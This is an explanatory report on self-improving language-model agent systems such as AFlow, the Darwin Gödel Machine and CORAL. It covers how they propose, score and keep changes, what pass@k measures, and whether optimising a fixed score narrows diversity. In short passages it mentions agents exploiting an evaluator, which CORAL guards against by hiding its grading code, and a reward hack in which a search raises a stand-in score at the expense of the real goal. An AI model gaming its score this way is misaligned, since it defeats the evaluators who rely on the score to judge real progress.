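# Self-improving multi-agent language-model systems and the risk of converging on a metric

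## How these systems change themselves and what the score does

A self-improving multi-agent system is software, built around one or more language models, that changes itself and keeps the changes that raise a numerical score. Until recently, engineers read through a system's failures, reworded an instruction or added a tool, and ran the tests again by hand. Language models now do much of this work. The score is often a pass rate, the share of tasks that a system solves. Critics argue that selecting for pass rate removes variety, and that goals with no known best answer, such as proposing research or making something new, depend on variety. Judging this criticism requires knowing what changes in these systems, what a pass rate measures and what kinds of variety might be lost.

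### What can change

An agent is a language model together with the code, prompts and tools that let it act on a task. The model itself takes in text, produces text and retains nothing between calls. The code around it, called the scaffold or harness, assembles the model's input, runs the commands the model writes, stores notes for later and determines what happens next. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a pair, the model's weights and its scaffold, and divides the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. In a multi-agent system, several agents, or several calls to one model under different roles, work on the same task. For example, one call might write a program while another looks for faults in it.

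Self-improving systems differ in which part they change:

- **Prompts and workflow.** A workflow is a fixed program of model calls and the logic that connects them. A change might reword an instruction, or add a step in which a second call checks the answer of the first.
- **The scaffold's code.** The agent edits the source files that it runs on, for instance to give itself a better tool for editing files.
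- **The policy.** This is the mapping from input to output that the model's weights define. Reinforcement learning changes it by sampling outputs, attaching a reward to each and adjusting the weights so that well-rewarded outputs become more probable.

Prompts and workflow are strictly part of the scaffold, but they deserve their own entry because a system that can only rearrange model calls can produce far fewer designs than one that can rewrite any of its code. Ren and colleagues note that changes to the weights cost more and take longer but carry over from task to task, whereas scaffold changes are quick to make and easy to undo.

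Systems described as self-improving work in quite different ways. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) distinguishes systems in which one agent redesigns another but stays the same itself from systems in which an agent edits its own codebase. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) sets out five levels, from purely manual improvement to general recursive self-improvement. At the middle level, a system proposes, applies and tests changes with no human involved, but the procedure that governs those changes stays fixed. Above that level, the procedure can also change. A system with a fixed procedure cannot change its selection rule, for better or worse.

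### Propose, score, keep

Whichever part changes, the cycle is much the same. The system proposes a change, runs the changed version on some tasks, scores the result, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. The proposal usually comes from a language model that has read the logs of earlier failures. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, a system that searches for workflows, write the problem in one line:

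W* = arg max G(W, T), over all W in S

Here W is a candidate system, T is the set of tasks, G is the metric and S is the set of all systems that the search can reach. W* is the member of S with the highest score. The formula was written for workflows, but it also fits code and weights if W stands for the whole system. No search can examine all of S, so the loop modifies versions it already has. When the loop changes weights, each reward shifts the model's probabilities slightly, so no single step accepts or rejects a whole design.

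G returns one number, so it does not distinguish between two systems with equal scores, however differently they work. Anything G does not measure, such as an unusual approach that might prove useful later, survives by luck or because another rule protects it. The same is true of a stepping stone, a design that scores poorly or moderately but leads to a better one.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) requires a system to prove that a change to itself is worthwhile before making it. The Gödel machine is a theoretical design that runs a problem solver alongside a program that searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms describing the hardware, the machine's own code, whatever is known of the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of future rewards. It tries pairs of a candidate rewrite and a proof until it finds a proof that making the rewrite now yields more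 utility than leaving the code alone. The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too. Because the value of leaving the code alone includes the value of continuing to search for something better, an accepted rewrite is the best one available relative to the axioms and the machine's resources. But the machine must ignore every useful change whose usefulness it cannot prove, which rules out nearly everything of interest for agents built on language models. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a testing tool for a coding agent, which may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another, depending on the model's training and the task. It therefore replaces proof with trials on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic marking. Schmidhuber had himself used an empirical rule in the 1990s, which undid self-changes that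 had not led to faster reward.

Tests make the loop practical, but they support a much weaker conclusion than proofs do. A trial shows only that one version did better than another on these tasks. A different line of changes may have led to a better design, so the search can stall at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves even though better ones exist. The dependence on a number was there from the start, since a Gödel machine maximises whatever utility function its designer writes down, and a proof cannot correct a badly chosen function.

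### What a pass rate measures

Researchers usually score generated code by running it against a set of tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, adopted this approach from earlier work. They preferred it to comparing a program's text with a reference solution because many different programs can do the same job. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and a program only has to pass those tests to count as correct. According to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a later version called HumanEval+ adds roughly 764 tests per problem to catch faulty programs that the original tests miss. The 2026 paper still treats pass@k as the standard measure.

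Pass@k, which Kulal and colleagues had already used in 2019, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts passes, so pass@1 allows a single attempt. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark score is the average over the benchmark's tasks. Extra attempts can raise it substantially. Chen and colleagues found that Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

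In practice p is unknown, so Chen and colleagues draw n samples, count the c that pass, and use 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) as the estimate, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples drawn from the n all fail, and the estimate is unbiased. Putting c/n into the original formula in place of p would give too low a figure on average for k above 1, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p.

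Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of four tasks with probability 0.3 per independent attempt, and training raises that probability to 0.9 on two tasks but lowers it to 0 on the other two. Average pass@1 then rises from 0.3 to 0.45, while average pass@10 falls from about 0.97 to about 0.5.

| | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
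| After training | 0.45 | 0.495 | 0.50 |

A loop that scores by pass@1 keeps this change, since the score has risen by half, but a loop that scores by pass@10 rejects it. The original model already scores higher at pass@2, and the trained model can't exceed 0.50 with any number of attempts, because it can no longer solve two of the four tasks. The numbers are invented, and training might just as well raise p on all four tasks. The example shows that pass@1 can rise while the range of solvable tasks shrinks, so anyone who reports only pass@1 can't tell which of the two happened.

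Whether more varied samples raise the score also depends on k. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. For one mid-sized model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Higher temperatures give more varied samples, and pass@100 requires only one of a hundred to be right.

Pass@k assumes that someone can pick the correct sample out of k, which in effect means having the tests, so it is not the better metric in general. A user who wants one answer from an autocomplete tool has no such help, so pass@1 is the sensible target for that user. Pass@k also doesn't measure diversity, because a model that writes the same correct program every time scores a perfect 1 at every k.

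### Two meanings of "open-ended"

Researchers call a goal open-ended in two senses, and arguments about self-improvement often slide between them.

In one type of problem, the best solution is unknown but the score is fixed. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collects 156 computer-science problems of this type. One asks for a program that packs a set of block shapes into the smallest possible grid. Nobody knows the optimal packing, but a checker can confirm that no shapes overlap and then compute the density, the share of the grid that the shapes cover. A human expert reached 87%, and GPT-5, a leading model of the time, reached 47%. The propose-score-keep loop applies to such a problem unchanged.

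In the other sense, there is no agreed or stable score. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) describes one such case. The researchers used OpenEvolve, a system in which a language model generates hundreds of candidate programs, to look for bijections, which are one-to-one matchings between two sets of mathematical objects. A computer could verify that a candidate gave the right counts, but not that its interpretation of the objects made mathematical sense. Many candidates came with elaborate definitions that failed when someone tried to construct an example. The researchers tried using a language model as a judge, but its scores were inconsistent. When the judge's score had a low weight, nonsensical candidates were not penalized; when it had a high weight, candidates that had scored well by chance misdirected the search. For goals like this, somebody has to choose a stand-in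 for G before the loop can start, and the results depend on that choice.

Another definition of open-endedness concerns a system's output rather than its goal. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls a system open-ended to an observer if the artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, s) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number s after seeing the first t. Novelty means that, for any t and any later s, there is a still later s′ with ℓ(t, s′) > ℓ(t, s), so there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict. Learnability means that ℓ(t′, s) < ℓ(t, s) whenever t < t′ < s, so seeing more of the history always reduces the expected error.

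An open-ended system must be both novel and learnable. A television showing random static is learnable, but once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, nothing it shows is new. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary, unrelated channels, there is novelty, but past channels don't help the observer predict the next. Open-endedness also depends on the observer and the time span. A series of new aircraft designs might be open-ended to an engineering student but not to a mouse, which can't make sense of them. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an agent trained on a vast range of simulated tasks, as open-ended for about a month of training, after which novelty levels off.

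Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as open-ended, even though it trains by playing against itself and is rewarded only for winning. Its successive strategies surprised expert players, who could then learn from them. A system with a fixed scoring rule can therefore still produce open-ended output. But AlphaGo's opponent improved along with it, whereas a fixed set of coding tasks does not get harder, and Hughes and colleagues stress that AlphaGo's inventiveness is limited to Go. Their definition also lets the observer choose the error function, and so decide what counts as interesting.

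### What might converge

This report uses "metric convergence", which is not an established term, to mean that a score-driven system settles on the narrow range of behaviours or designs that raise its score. At least three different things can narrow in this way, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

A model's answers can become more alike, and *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks* (Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn, 2018) shows why standard training pushes them that way. If the objective is an average of scores given to single outputs, a sufficiently flexible model does best by putting all its probability on the best output for each input. The same is true of an average reward, except that under pass-or-fail scoring all passing answers tie, so the objective neither penalizes nor preserves variety among correct answers.

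Researchers disagree about how similar models' answers already are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that answers to open-ended prompts are very similar, both when one model answers repeatedly and across different models. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined its central results. The best-known result, that answers to a request for a metaphor about time fall into two clusters, did not hold up. Much of the measured similarity came from answering the same prompt, but some remained after accounting for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

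The designs a search keeps can also converge, even if each design gives varied answers. Guttenberg and colleagues describe how optimisation moves candidates near the same local optimum closer together, and how the fittest type in an evolving population crowds out the rest.

Finally, the agents in a group can become alike or fall into a shared routine. The closest precedent is coevolution, in which evolving programs' scores depend partly on their interactions with one another. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) credits coevolution with several impressive successes but reports that it often settled into mediocre stable states or cycled without progress.

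### Four views of the risk

On one view, self-improvement needs a fixed score, and AFlow shows how far a search can get with one. Other systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, keep the score but add an archive of earlier agents, including weaker ones, so that the search can return to a line of development it had left. In *CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), agents supply the reward themselves by scoring one another's work on a scale the designers fixed in advance. The most radical critics argue that fixed metrics misdirect open-ended work, and they draw on Lehman and Stanley's novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards only new behaviour.

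## The view that a fixed score is what makes self-improvement work

A language model can propose changes to a system much faster than people can review them, and most of its proposals do not help. Zhang and colleagues built AFlow, which searches for better workflows. In one logged run on competition mathematics problems, the model proposed 18 changes between rounds 2 and 19. Five scored higher than the workflow they modified, and three scored zero. Nobody could have identified the better changes from the model's descriptions. Three changes to the same workflow had practically the same description, adding a vote among several answers, but their scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.53. A repeatable score lets a system discard the bad changes without human review instead of accumulating them all.

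The scoring method also has to stay the same from round to round. Otherwise, a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 could mean a better system or an easier test. The method can be fixed even when nobody knows the best answer, as with shape packing, so a search can find better solutions than its designers could have.

People who hold this view can accept that such a search narrows, because its purpose is to settle on designs that work. Narrowing does harm only if the search discards intermediate designs that would have led to the best ones, or if the score leaves out something that matters.

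### Workflows as code

AFlow builds workflows out of nodes and edges. A node is one call to a language model, with settings for the model, prompt, temperature and output format. Edges determine the order in which the nodes run and what passes between them. AFlow writes its edges as Python code, so a workflow can contain loops and conditions, which are awkward to express in a plain graph.

The search can also use operators, which are ready-made combinations of nodes that Zhang and colleagues took from earlier work. The Ensemble operator picks one answer from several. Review and Revise uses one call to criticise an answer and another to rewrite it. Test runs generated code on test cases and, if the code fails, prompts the model to repair it. Programmer answers a question by writing and running a Python program. Custom is a plain node, and the search writes its prompt.

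AFlow fixes the model, the temperature and the output format, and searches over prompts, operators and the code that connects them, though in principle the search could vary everything about a workflow. The best workflow it found for MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, generates three solutions, selects one with Ensemble, runs the tests, and makes one more call to fix the program if it fails.

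### How the search runs

AFlow adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of options by repeatedly extending the promising ones. Each node in AFlow's tree is a complete workflow, and the root is a blank template, a single model call with no special prompt. Before the search starts, AFlow randomly splits the benchmark into 20% for validation and 80% for the final test. It then runs the blank template five times on the validation problems and keeps the ones whose scores vary most.

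Each round has four steps:

1. **Selection.** AFlow draws one workflow to build on from the highest-scoring ones so far and the blank template.
2. **Expansion.** A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the experiments, makes a single change to that workflow. Its input includes earlier changes to the same workflow, how each turned out, and logs that set the workflow's answers beside the expected ones.
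3. **Evaluation.** AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the validation problems and computes the mean and standard deviation of its scores.
4. **Recording.** AFlow stores the score, the change and whether the change was an improvement. It attaches this record to the parent workflow, so the model sees it if the search selects that parent again.

The run ends after 20 rounds, or earlier if the average score of the top three workflows has not improved for five rounds. The values of three workflows and five rounds come from an appendix to the paper.

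The selection step determines how strongly the score steers the search. If n workflows are eligible and workflow i has score s_i, the probability of choosing it is

P(i) = λ · (1/n) + (1 − λ) · exp(α(s_i − s_max)) / Σ_j exp(α(s_j − s_max))

where s_max is the highest score among them. The first term gives every eligible workflow an equal share, and the second favours high scores. The parameter λ, set to 0.2, divides the probability between the two terms, while α, set to 0.4, controls how quickly a workflow's chances fall as its score drops below the best.

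Suppose three workflows have scores of 90, 85 and 50. The exponentials are 1, about 0.135 and practically zero, so the second term gives the workflows shares of 0.88, 0.12 and 0. Multiplying these by 0.8 and adding 0.2/3 to each gives probabilities of about 0.77, 0.16 and 0.07, and the worst workflow's 0.07 comes from the equal share.

The result depends heavily on the units of the scores, because α multiplies the difference between them. Writing the same scores as 0.90, 0.85 and 0.50 makes the draw nearly even. The appendix also swaps the two parameters, which flattens the draw further.

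| Score scale | λ | α | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The paper does not specify which scale the formula uses. Its logs record scores between 0 and 1, but the code might rescale them before selection. In the mathematics run, round 5 produced the best workflow, yet only two of the next 14 rounds built on it. That fits a fairly even draw among workflows better than a strong preference for the best one, although one run is not enough to be sure.

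### What narrows the search and what widens it

Whatever the scale, the formula applies only to workflows that are already eligible. A stepping stone outside the top few can never become a parent, though it could in a system with an archive. The choice of validation problems also narrows the search. If the blank template fails a problem on all five runs, its score on that problem doesn't vary, so the problem is likely to drop out. This saves money and concentrates the testing on problems where scores are most likely to change. But a workflow that could solve problems the blank template never solves would get little credit for it.

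The instructions to the model also narrow the search by capping the complexity of a workflow and recommending particular techniques by name, including review, revision and ensembles. At least 14 of the 18 changes in the mathematics run involve an ensemble. Zhang and colleagues report that AFlow still arrived at an ensemble-like structure when they removed the operators, and they take this as a sign that it can design workflows independently. But the standard instructions describe an ensemble in some detail, so the model did not have to invent the idea.

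Two features have the opposite effect. The equal share gives every eligible workflow some chance of being selected, and the blank template lets the search start over in any round. The mathematics run started over in round 8, returning to the blank template, its first workflow, although at least three others had higher scores. The new branch scored 0.43, below the template's 0.49, and the search never extended it. The appendix's version of the algorithm would not have allowed this step, because it draws only from the top three workflows and leaves the blank template out.

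Zhang and colleagues also argue that AFlow can reach any workflow in its search space and so avoid local optima, because code can express every arrangement of nodes and the model has some chance of proposing any valid change. This argument assumes unlimited time, but AFlow runs for at most 20 rounds, so it will probably not find a design that the model is very unlikely to propose.

Small gains in the score may also not reflect real progress. In the mathematics run, the score rose from 0.5244 in round 2 to 0.5277 in round 3. The logged figures are consistent with 119 problems run five times each, which would make the gain two more correct answers out of 595. AFlow recorded the change as a success, and the run's best workflow descends from the round 3 workflow. Repeating each evaluation reduces the noise from the model's randomness, but not the noise from which problems happen to be in the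 validation set.

### What AFlow achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested AFlow in 2024, running the workflows with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from that year. The six benchmarks were HotpotQA and DROP for reading comprehension, HumanEval and MBPP for Python programming, and GSM8K and MATH for mathematics. The hand-designed method with the highest average score was self-consistency, which has the model reason step by step five times and takes the most common answer.

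| | HotpotQA | DROP | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single direct call | 68.1 | 68.3 | 87.0 | 71.8 | 92.7 | 48.6 | 72.8 |
| Self-consistency | 68.9 | 78.8 | 91.6 | 73.6 | 92.7 | 50.4 | 76.0 |
| ADAS | 64.5 | 76.6 | 82.4 | 53.4 | 90.8 | 35.4 | 67.2 |
| AFlow | 73.5 | 80.6 | 94.7 | 83.4 | 93.5 | 56.2 | 80.3 |

AFlow came first on every benchmark when tested on the 80% of problems held out from the search, but its margins varied a good deal. On HumanEval, it beat self-consistency by about four problems out of about 131. Its lead on MBPP was much larger, at ten points, but its Test operator could run each program against the first of the problem's own test cases. Self-consistency had no access to a test case, so some of that lead may not come from a better arrangement of calls.

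ADAS, which Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune introduced in 2024, also uses a score to search over workflows written as code. In this comparison, which AFlow's developers ran themselves, ADAS did worse on average than a single direct call, despite having 30 rounds to AFlow's 20. Zhang and colleagues blame the way ADAS puts every earlier workflow and its score into the model's prompt. As the code accumulates, they argue, the model fails to identify which changes helped and explores endless possibilities instead of looking for the best workflow. ADAS's best design for HotpotQA has three "experts" answer the question, then twice retrieves, verifies and refines information before a final call combines everything. A fixed score was evidently not enough to make that search succeed, and the rule for choosing a parent workflow and the record of past changes also mattered.

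The workflows are also tailored to the model that ran them during the search. A HumanEval workflow that AFlow found using DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 94.7 on that model but only 90.8 on GPT-4o-mini, slightly below self-consistency. The cost results favour automated design, because DeepSeek-V2.5, running the workflow found with GPT-4o-mini, matched a direct call to the much larger GPT-4o at under 5% of the price.

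AFlow is fairly weak evidence that scored search finds designs people have not thought of. Its best workflows recombine known techniques, and Zhang and colleagues stress how closely one of its MBPP workflows resembles a published, hand-designed system. AFlow does show that a score can replace much of the manual work of choosing and tuning such techniques. Zhang and colleagues limit the main method to reasoning tasks with numerical evaluation, though they try a model judge on two open-ended tasks in an appendix.

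### From workflows to code and open problems

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* tests an agent that edits its own codebase against a fixed benchmark. The agent's pass rate rose from 17% to 53% on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. A threefold rise is much less likely to be noise than the difference of a few answers between some of AFlow's rounds. However, the result covers only tasks that have tests, and only a subset of those.

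Problems whose best solution is unknown are a better test of whether scored search can go beyond what people have done. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has up to four coding agents work on such problems at once. In earlier systems of this kind, such as OpenEvolve, a fixed program chooses which previous solutions to show the model, and the model writes a variation. In CORAL, the agents themselves decide which earlier work to read, when to run their own tests, when to submit a solution and what to write down for later.

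The agents control almost everything about the search except the evaluator, which defines success. An agent submits a solution with a single command, and a separate process grades it and returns a score with some feedback. CORAL hides the grading code, partly to stop agents from exploiting it.

Each agent works on its own copy of the files, and the group shares a folder of scored attempts, notes, and reusable procedures called skills. In one note from a task about speeding up a program, an agent described moving an operation from the processor's busiest unit to one with spare capacity. The agent wrote that the change saved six cycles, explained why it worked, and warned that a similar change elsewhere had made the program slower. The agents' weights never change, but the notes and skills change the starting point for later attempts.

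CORAL also interrupts the agents with reminders, which Qu and colleagues call heartbeats. After every evaluation, it prompts the agent to write down what it learned. After every ten evaluations, it prompts for a tidier summary of the shared notes. If an agent goes five evaluations without improving, CORAL instructs it to try a fundamentally different approach, starting from the best-scoring attempt so far. This last reminder directly addresses the problem of local optima, but it still relies on the score to detect that an agent is stuck and to choose where the agent restarts.

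With one agent running Claude Opus 4.6, CORAL equalled or beat three earlier search systems on all 11 problems in two suites, one on mathematics and one on computer systems. Qu and colleagues count eight new records, but in their rounded figures six results beat the previous best, four equal it and one is very slightly behind. Some leads are tiny, such as the rise from 2.6359 to 2.6360 on a circle-packing problem. CORAL also needed far fewer evaluations, 11 on that problem against 100 for OpenEvolve. But the 11 exclude the tests its agents ran before each submission.

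The clearest result comes from an engineering exercise published by Anthropic to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. The starting program takes 147,734 cycles, and the best previously known solution took 1,363. OpenEvolve reached 2,740, a single CORAL agent reached 1,350, and four agents working together reached 1,103. On the shape-packing problem from FrontierCS, one agent covered 80.2% of the grid and four covered 84.2%, short of the human expert's 87%. Four agents with web access reached 89.4%, though it is harder to know how much of the method they devised themselves.

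Qu and colleagues removed parts of the system to test their effect. A single agent that could not write notes or skills ended at 1,601 cycles instead of 1,350, and it also did worse on shape packing and a scheduling problem. On all three tasks, four cooperating agents beat the best of four agents working separately. The researchers conclude that the gain does not come merely from extra computing. The evaluation counts leave some room for doubt, because the four-agent run on the engineering task used 596 evaluations and the single-agent run used 56. Four separate runs of that length would have used only 224 in total.

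Sharing did visibly contribute to the results. On the engineering task, 36% of attempts built directly on another agent's code, and these produced 66% of the new records. The evidence that the agents explored different ideas is weaker. Qu and colleagues compared the keywords in the agents' descriptions of their attempts and found an average overlap of 0.43 between pairs, measured as shared keywords divided by all keywords that either agent used. They infer that more than half of each agent's vocabulary was unique, but if two lists are of equal length, an overlap of 0.43 means that each agent shared about 60% of its keywords with the other. All four agents also finished on the same best score, 1,103 cycles. The group had beaten every earlier solution by a wide margin, so this is hardly a failure on a task with one well-defined goal.

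### A score worth optimising

All of this depends on having the right score. Qu and colleagues say that CORAL assumes a "reasonably well-specified evaluator", and that evaluators for many important problems are hard to obtain, incomplete or ambiguous. They suggest that in such cases the evaluation may have to change along with the solutions, for instance through learned critics or negotiation with people about what counts as progress. That would remove the fixed score that their own results depend on.

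Even a correct score can be too coarse to guide a search. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, a guide for users of the program-search system AlphaEvolve, warns that the search stalls if the score cannot distinguish a near miss from a poor solution. It recommends adding a finer measure of partial progress. For a program that plays matches, the score might be the number of matches won plus a weight times the share of points won.

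The weight w must therefore be chosen carefully. Suppose program A wins three matches with 20% of the points, and program B wins two matches with 90%. With w = 0.5, A scores 3.1 and B scores 2.45, so the points only break ties. With w = 2, A scores 3.4 and B scores 3.8, so the search prefers B even though it wins fewer matches. Google Cloud describes this outcome as a reward hack, because the search improves the stand-in at the expense of the real goal. The mistake is easy to correct here because anyone can count matches, but nobody can check the weight this way without an agreed measure of success.

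## The view that an archive keeps score-driven search from narrowing

AFlow builds only on its few best workflows and a blank template, so it never returns to a design that scores badly at first. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a coding agent that rewrites its own code, archives every working version of itself and can start the next change from any of them. Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind AFlow, built DGM in 2025. They accept a fixed score, but argue that always building on the latest or best version can leave the search stuck at a local optimum, and that an archive reduces this risk.

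The reasoning comes from evolution. A search that keeps only improvements throws away stepping stones, such as an agent with a useful new tool that it does not yet use well. Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, claims in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that some weaker ancestors in the DGM's history were instrumental in later breakthroughs, and that simple hill-climbing, which always moves to a better-scoring version, might have discarded them.

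The researchers chose coding because the benchmark and self-improvement then involve the same kind of work, in which the agent receives a codebase and a description of a problem and edits the code. An agent that scores higher should therefore be better at improving itself as well as at programming. Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) dispute it because they found a mismatch between agents' benchmark scores and their potential for further self-improvement. If they are right, there is more reason to keep agents other than the top scorer, but the score is also a poorer guide to which of them to develop further.

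### One iteration

The first agent in the archive runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and has only two tools. One executes shell commands, and the other displays or overwrites whole files. The model's weights never change during a run, so all improvement has to come from changes to the scaffold.

An iteration begins when the DGM draws a parent from the archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses the parent by following a fixed prompt, although Zhang and colleagues describe the parent as analysing its own test logs. The separate model reads the log of an attempt at a benchmark task, along with the task's hidden tests, and proposes one feature, written as a software issue. Showing o1 the hidden tests could let answers leak into the agent's code, but Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of memorised solutions.

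The parent then treats the proposal as an ordinary coding task, with its own source code as the codebase. The edited copy is its child. The child first attempts 10 benchmark tasks, which mainly show whether it can still edit code. If it can't, the DGM discards it, since it could neither solve tasks nor modify itself. Otherwise it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software issues, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140. Testing in stages saves a good deal of money, because running one agent on 60 tasks costs about $350.

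Every new agent that can still edit code enters the archive, whatever its score. A run produces one new agent in each of its 80 iterations. In the SWE-bench run, 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) could still edit code.

### How the DGM chooses a parent

The draw favours agents that score well and have few children. Each agent i gets a weight

w_i = s_i · h_i, where s_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(α_i − α_0))) and h_i = 1 / (1 + n_i)

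Here α_i is the share of tasks agent i has solved, and n_i is the number of its children that can still edit code. The constants are λ = 10 and α_0 = 0.5. The probability of drawing agent i is its weight divided by the sum of all weights.

The term s_i rises with an agent's score along an S-shaped curve. It is 0.5 at a score of 50%, about 0.12 at 30% and about 0.05 at 20%. An agent that solved nothing would still have about 0.007, so no agent in the archive ever drops out completely. The term h_i halves an agent's weight after its first working child and cuts it to a tenth of its original value after its ninth.

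Suppose the archive holds only a strong agent at 50% and a weaker one at 30%, and the weaker one has no children.

| Working children of the strong agent | Its weight | Weight of the weaker agent | Chance of drawing the strong agent | Chance of drawing the weaker agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 81% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 46% | 54% |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 30% | 70% |

The strong agent is at first much more likely to be chosen as a parent, but once it has four working children, the weaker agent is more likely to be chosen. The weaker agent's weight also halves when it has its first child. This rule spreads attempts across the archive much more than AFlow's does, because AFlow makes very few workflows eligible for selection.

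### What the DGM achieved

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the initial agent. Zhang and colleagues also ran the DGM on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages that mostly involve writing a single file. OpenAI's o3-mini attempted these tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still modified the agent. The pass rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole benchmark.

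The initial agent did equally well on both sets of Polyglot tasks, so the seven-point gap for the final agent suggests that part of its gain was specific to the tasks used in the search. Some of the gap may also be luck, since the highest of several dozen noisy scores is usually an overestimate. The SWE-bench result has no such check, because the 50.0% comes from the same pool of tasks that guided the search. That pool is also narrow, since all 200 tasks come from three Python projects, about three quarters of them from the web framework Django.

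In April 2025, the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks, also using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The DGM therefore roughly matched what human designers had achieved with that model, and did so in about two weeks for about $22,000. Closed commercial systems were already ahead, and newer models have since scored well above 50% on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison between the DGM and stripped-down versions of itself is less dated, because every version used the same models.

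The changes are sensible and fairly conventional. Later agents can view a range of lines instead of a whole file, and can replace one exact piece of text. They reject a proposed fix if it is empty or touches only test files, then start again, up to three attempts. They also generate several solutions and use another model call to choose the best. AFlow's search found much the same idea. This might be because different searches converge on what raises a pass rate, but the model's tendencies could explain the resemblance equally well, since both searches used versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write their changes.

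### Did weaker agents really lead to better ones?

In the SWE-bench run, the line of descent that produced the best agent included two agents, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored below their parents. The DGM still kept building on that line and reached an agent better than all its predecessors. This is the paper's most direct evidence for stepping stones.

However, a lower score does not always mean a worse agent. If an agent had an even chance of solving each of 60 tasks, its score would vary between repeated tests with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. The real figure is probably smaller, since agents solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, but a drop of a few points could still be chance. An archive also helps by keeping good agents that scored low by chance, a benefit that doesn't depend on bad designs leading to good ones.

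Another advantage is that the DGM can attempt the same idea several times, because it can return to earlier agents. In the same run, two agents came from proposals to make the file editor more precise. Agent 6 kept the old editing command, added options for changing particular lines or words, and scored 23.3%. Agent 24 replaced the command with one that swaps an exact string for another, and scored 40.5%. A search that had tried the idea only once, in agent 6's form, might have abandoned it.

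Agent 24 was also the run's most productive ancestor. Zhang and colleagues describe an "explosion of innovations" built on it, and its string-replacement command is among the changes that led to the best agent. The run contains detours through lower-scoring agents, but Agent 24 scored 40.5%, twice the initial agent's score, so a search for high scores would have favored it even without an archive.

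### What the ablations separate

Zhang and colleagues used ablation, removing parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered. In one version, the initial agent makes every change, so improvements to the agent never improve the process of changing it. Another has no archive and always modifies the latest working agent. A third, DGM Greedy, keeps the archive but always branches from the best agent in it.

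| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Initial agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| DGM Greedy | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Removing the archive eliminates nearly all of the gain on SWE-bench and all of it on Polyglot. The difference can't be credited to diversity alone, because an archive lets the system undo mistakes as well as explore several lines of development. The version without an archive is an unusually weak baseline. It accepts each new agent that can still edit code, even if the score has collapsed, and it can never go back. One bad change therefore harms all later agents, whereas an ordinary hill-climber would reject that change.

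DGM Greedy can undo mistakes but doesn't deliberately explore, so it helps separate the two effects. On SWE-bench, it scores 16.7 points more than the version without an archive, and the full DGM adds another 10.3. On Polyglot, the gains are 16 and 8 points. Roughly two thirds of the archive's apparent benefit therefore comes from being able to return to the best agent so far, and about a third from branching from other agents.

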